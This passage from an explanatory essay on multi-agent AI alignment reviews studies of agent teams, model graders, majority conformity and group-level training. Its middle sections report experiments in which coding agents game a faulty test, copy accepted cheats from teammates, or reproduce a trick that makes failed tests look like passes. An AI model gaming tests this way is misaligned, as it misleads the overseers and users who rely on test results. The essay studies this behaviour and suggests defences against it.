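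When Shen and colleagues graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own specification, they found no consistent gap between teams and single agents, which differed in only some of the tasks. Two problems weaken this as evidence that aligned agents form an aligned team. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, so teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their teams hardly functioned.

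### How far to trust the graders

The consultancy results depend on language models as graders. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of seven models from different companies to reduce the risk that a model favours its own style. They also told the human raters to judge what a proposal would do if someone carried it out, in case the models were rewarding cautious wording. The models' scores correlated moderately with the human ratings (0.57). On the same 74 proposals, the gap was 0.43 in the models' scores and 0.34 in the human ratings, so the models may exaggerate it somewhat.

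The human ratings have limits too. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The raters were online workers with no special training in ethics. All 74 proposals they rated came from Opus 4.1, so the finding that the consultancy gap nearly closed with Opus 4.5 rests on the model graders alone.

The business scores also partly build in the conflict with ethics. Graders are instructed to judge whether a proposal addresses the client's problem or replaces it with an easier or more ethical one, so a single agent that proposes that the bank make fairer loans loses business points for doing so. The two software tasks avoid these problems because a program counts the results, but a count is a crude measure of ethics, since a system that treats every patient for sepsis gets a perfect ethics score whatever the treatment costs.

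### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested directly whether agents behave differently after seeing what others do. Its 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

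When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. With the same model and the same rule, 94% of agents cheated when they saw a record containing a cheat that the check had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The label explains part of this. With nobody to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But a rejected cheat also showed agents how to pass. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

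Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after it was planted to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not randomly assign agents to these two groups, so this difference is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments in which Vaid controlled the record. When the agents moved to a second problem, none cheated.

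Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat with no label, but 82% cheated after the same warning about one labeled as accepted. Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted.

The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta showed models the code of a teammate that had learned in training to make failed tests look like passes. Given ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. A low rate doesn't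 necessarily mean a model has good values, because it may have failed to recognise the trick or to reproduce it. That is unlikely to explain Opus 5.5's result, since it identified the faulty test every time. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents that reviewed code reduced the number of cheats but also rejected some honest solutions.

### When a majority outweighs a model's own view

Agents can also give up a position simply because most others hold a different one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents that each held one of two opinions. At each step, the program told one agent everyone else's opinion and asked for its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the model's usual opinion nearly always followed

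½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where m is the share of the group with that opinion minus the share against it, h is the strength of the model's own preference, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses its usual opinion 60% of the time. If more than about 60% of the group starts with the other opinion, that share typically grows to about 96%. It stays there because each agent then chooses its usual opinion only about 4% of the time. If h is 0.3, the agents' preference for their usual opinion is strong enough to bring the group back to it from any starting point.

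Groups of Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, but they always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, for example. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold the opposite of their model's usual opinion. Either opinion could be the better one. The agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems (2025)* found in a simple coordination game that interaction can create biases that no single agent has, and that the effect doesn't change steadily with group size.

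### Alignment as a social process

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, conclude that researchers should treat alignment as a social process that continues as agents interact, rather than as a property of each agent. They distinguish alignment with a shared task, with the preferences of particular users, and with human values in general. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a transport company must deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All the agents want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on a plan that delivers the aid efficiently but leaves out the people in most need.

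Carichon and colleagues define an agent as aligned in a society if its objectives fit with those of the other agents without compromising the plurality of users' values or human well-being. The loyal agents in the prisoner's dilemma don't meet this definition because their objectives don't fit together. The definition is also very demanding, since no plan can satisfy both the charity and the governments when aid is scarce. Carichon and colleagues accept that agents may have to choose among compromises, but their definition doesn't determine which one. Much of their evidence comes from human groups, such as research on people who leave a problem for someone else to deal with. The experiments with teams and shared records have since found comparable behaviour in language models.

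*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, sorts values into three levels. Universal values are at the top, those of nations and industries in the middle, and those of organisations at the bottom, with each level constraining the ones below. The survey leaves out the values of individuals. In the hospital, examples from the three levels might be protecting life, medical confidentiality and the rule about stopping for trolleys. The levels help when a hospital's rule conflicts with the law, but not when two departments at the same level want different things. Zeng and colleagues treat that as an organisational problem of developing shared norms and ways to coordinate.

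If organisation matters this much, a good structure might also make up for unreliable agents, as it does in companies where different people make and approve payments. *Artificial Organisations (2026)* describes a system for writing documents in which the agents that check the work see different information from those that write it. When the researchers gave it an impossible task, the system first tried to invent material, but over five rounds it moved to refusing and proposing alternatives. A single task is weak evidence, but it suggests that dividing information isn't harmful in itself. In the consultancy, the division hid the ethical problem from most agents, whereas here it let the checkers judge the work independently.

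### Whether better training of single models is enough

A developer could reply that these results call for better models, not a new theory of alignment. Großmann, who argues that alignment doesn't compose, concedes that none of the studies he cites showed that its agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Opus 4.1 wasn't, since the proposals that single agents agreed to write averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics. Perhaps groups only expose weaknesses that each agent already has. Two gaps nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Opus 5.5 had a perfect record, which suggests that training can remove many of these weaknesses.

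Developers may not need groups to find such weaknesses. In several of Vaid's experiments, the cheating teammate was only an entry planted in a file, so a developer could run the same test on a single agent. De Marzo and colleagues predicted which groups would get stuck from how one agent responds to majorities of different sizes. The second premise may therefore be repairable, since tests cover more of what an agent will encounter if they show it what teammates might do, write or approve.

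The reply works less well for the third premise. Training an agent to serve its user more faithfully doesn't help two users whose agents both defect, and it could make the fight over the programming language worse. Anthropic concluded from its experiments that neither greater intelligence nor individual alignment ensures coordination, and found that its most capable models often locked rivals out before they made peace. Training single models better may be enough when one developer supplies every agent and the agents all work for the same people. When they work for different people, the specification also has to cover how agents treat one another's users, and a developer can't make other companies' agents follow it.

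### What training on group outcomes would need

The alternative is to train agents based on their group's behavior. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many multiagent systems rely on prompts alone and predicts that this will change. Existing methods for joint training mostly reward a team for correct answers, and rewarding it for acceptable conduct would require several additions.

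Raters would have to see what the group did, not only the group's account of it. Someone who read only the news system's documentation would have approved of the system, although its code promoted false articles. Checking code, or the emails of up to 16 agents, takes much longer than the few seconds contractors needed to compare two video clips, so developers would probably rely on model graders, which have the weaknesses described above.

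The labels would also have to cover everyone affected. In the consultancy, the bank might be satisfied with a plan that harms its borrowers, so its ratings would not be enough. Somebody would have to decide how to weigh the borrowers' interests against the bank's.

Training would then have to assign credit among the agents. Suppose one agent objects to the bank's plan, the others ignore the objection, and raters condemn the plan. If all the agents share the penalty, the one that objected gains nothing by objecting. It would need a separate reward, but agents could earn that reward by objecting to everything unless someone also judged whether each objection was sound.

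Finally, the agents would need practice with many different partners. Five models can form 70 different teams of four if a team can include the same model more than once, even before anyone assigns roles, and new models appear every few months. Developers would have to keep some teams out of training and test on those. Otherwise, they would learn only that the agents behave well with familiar partners.
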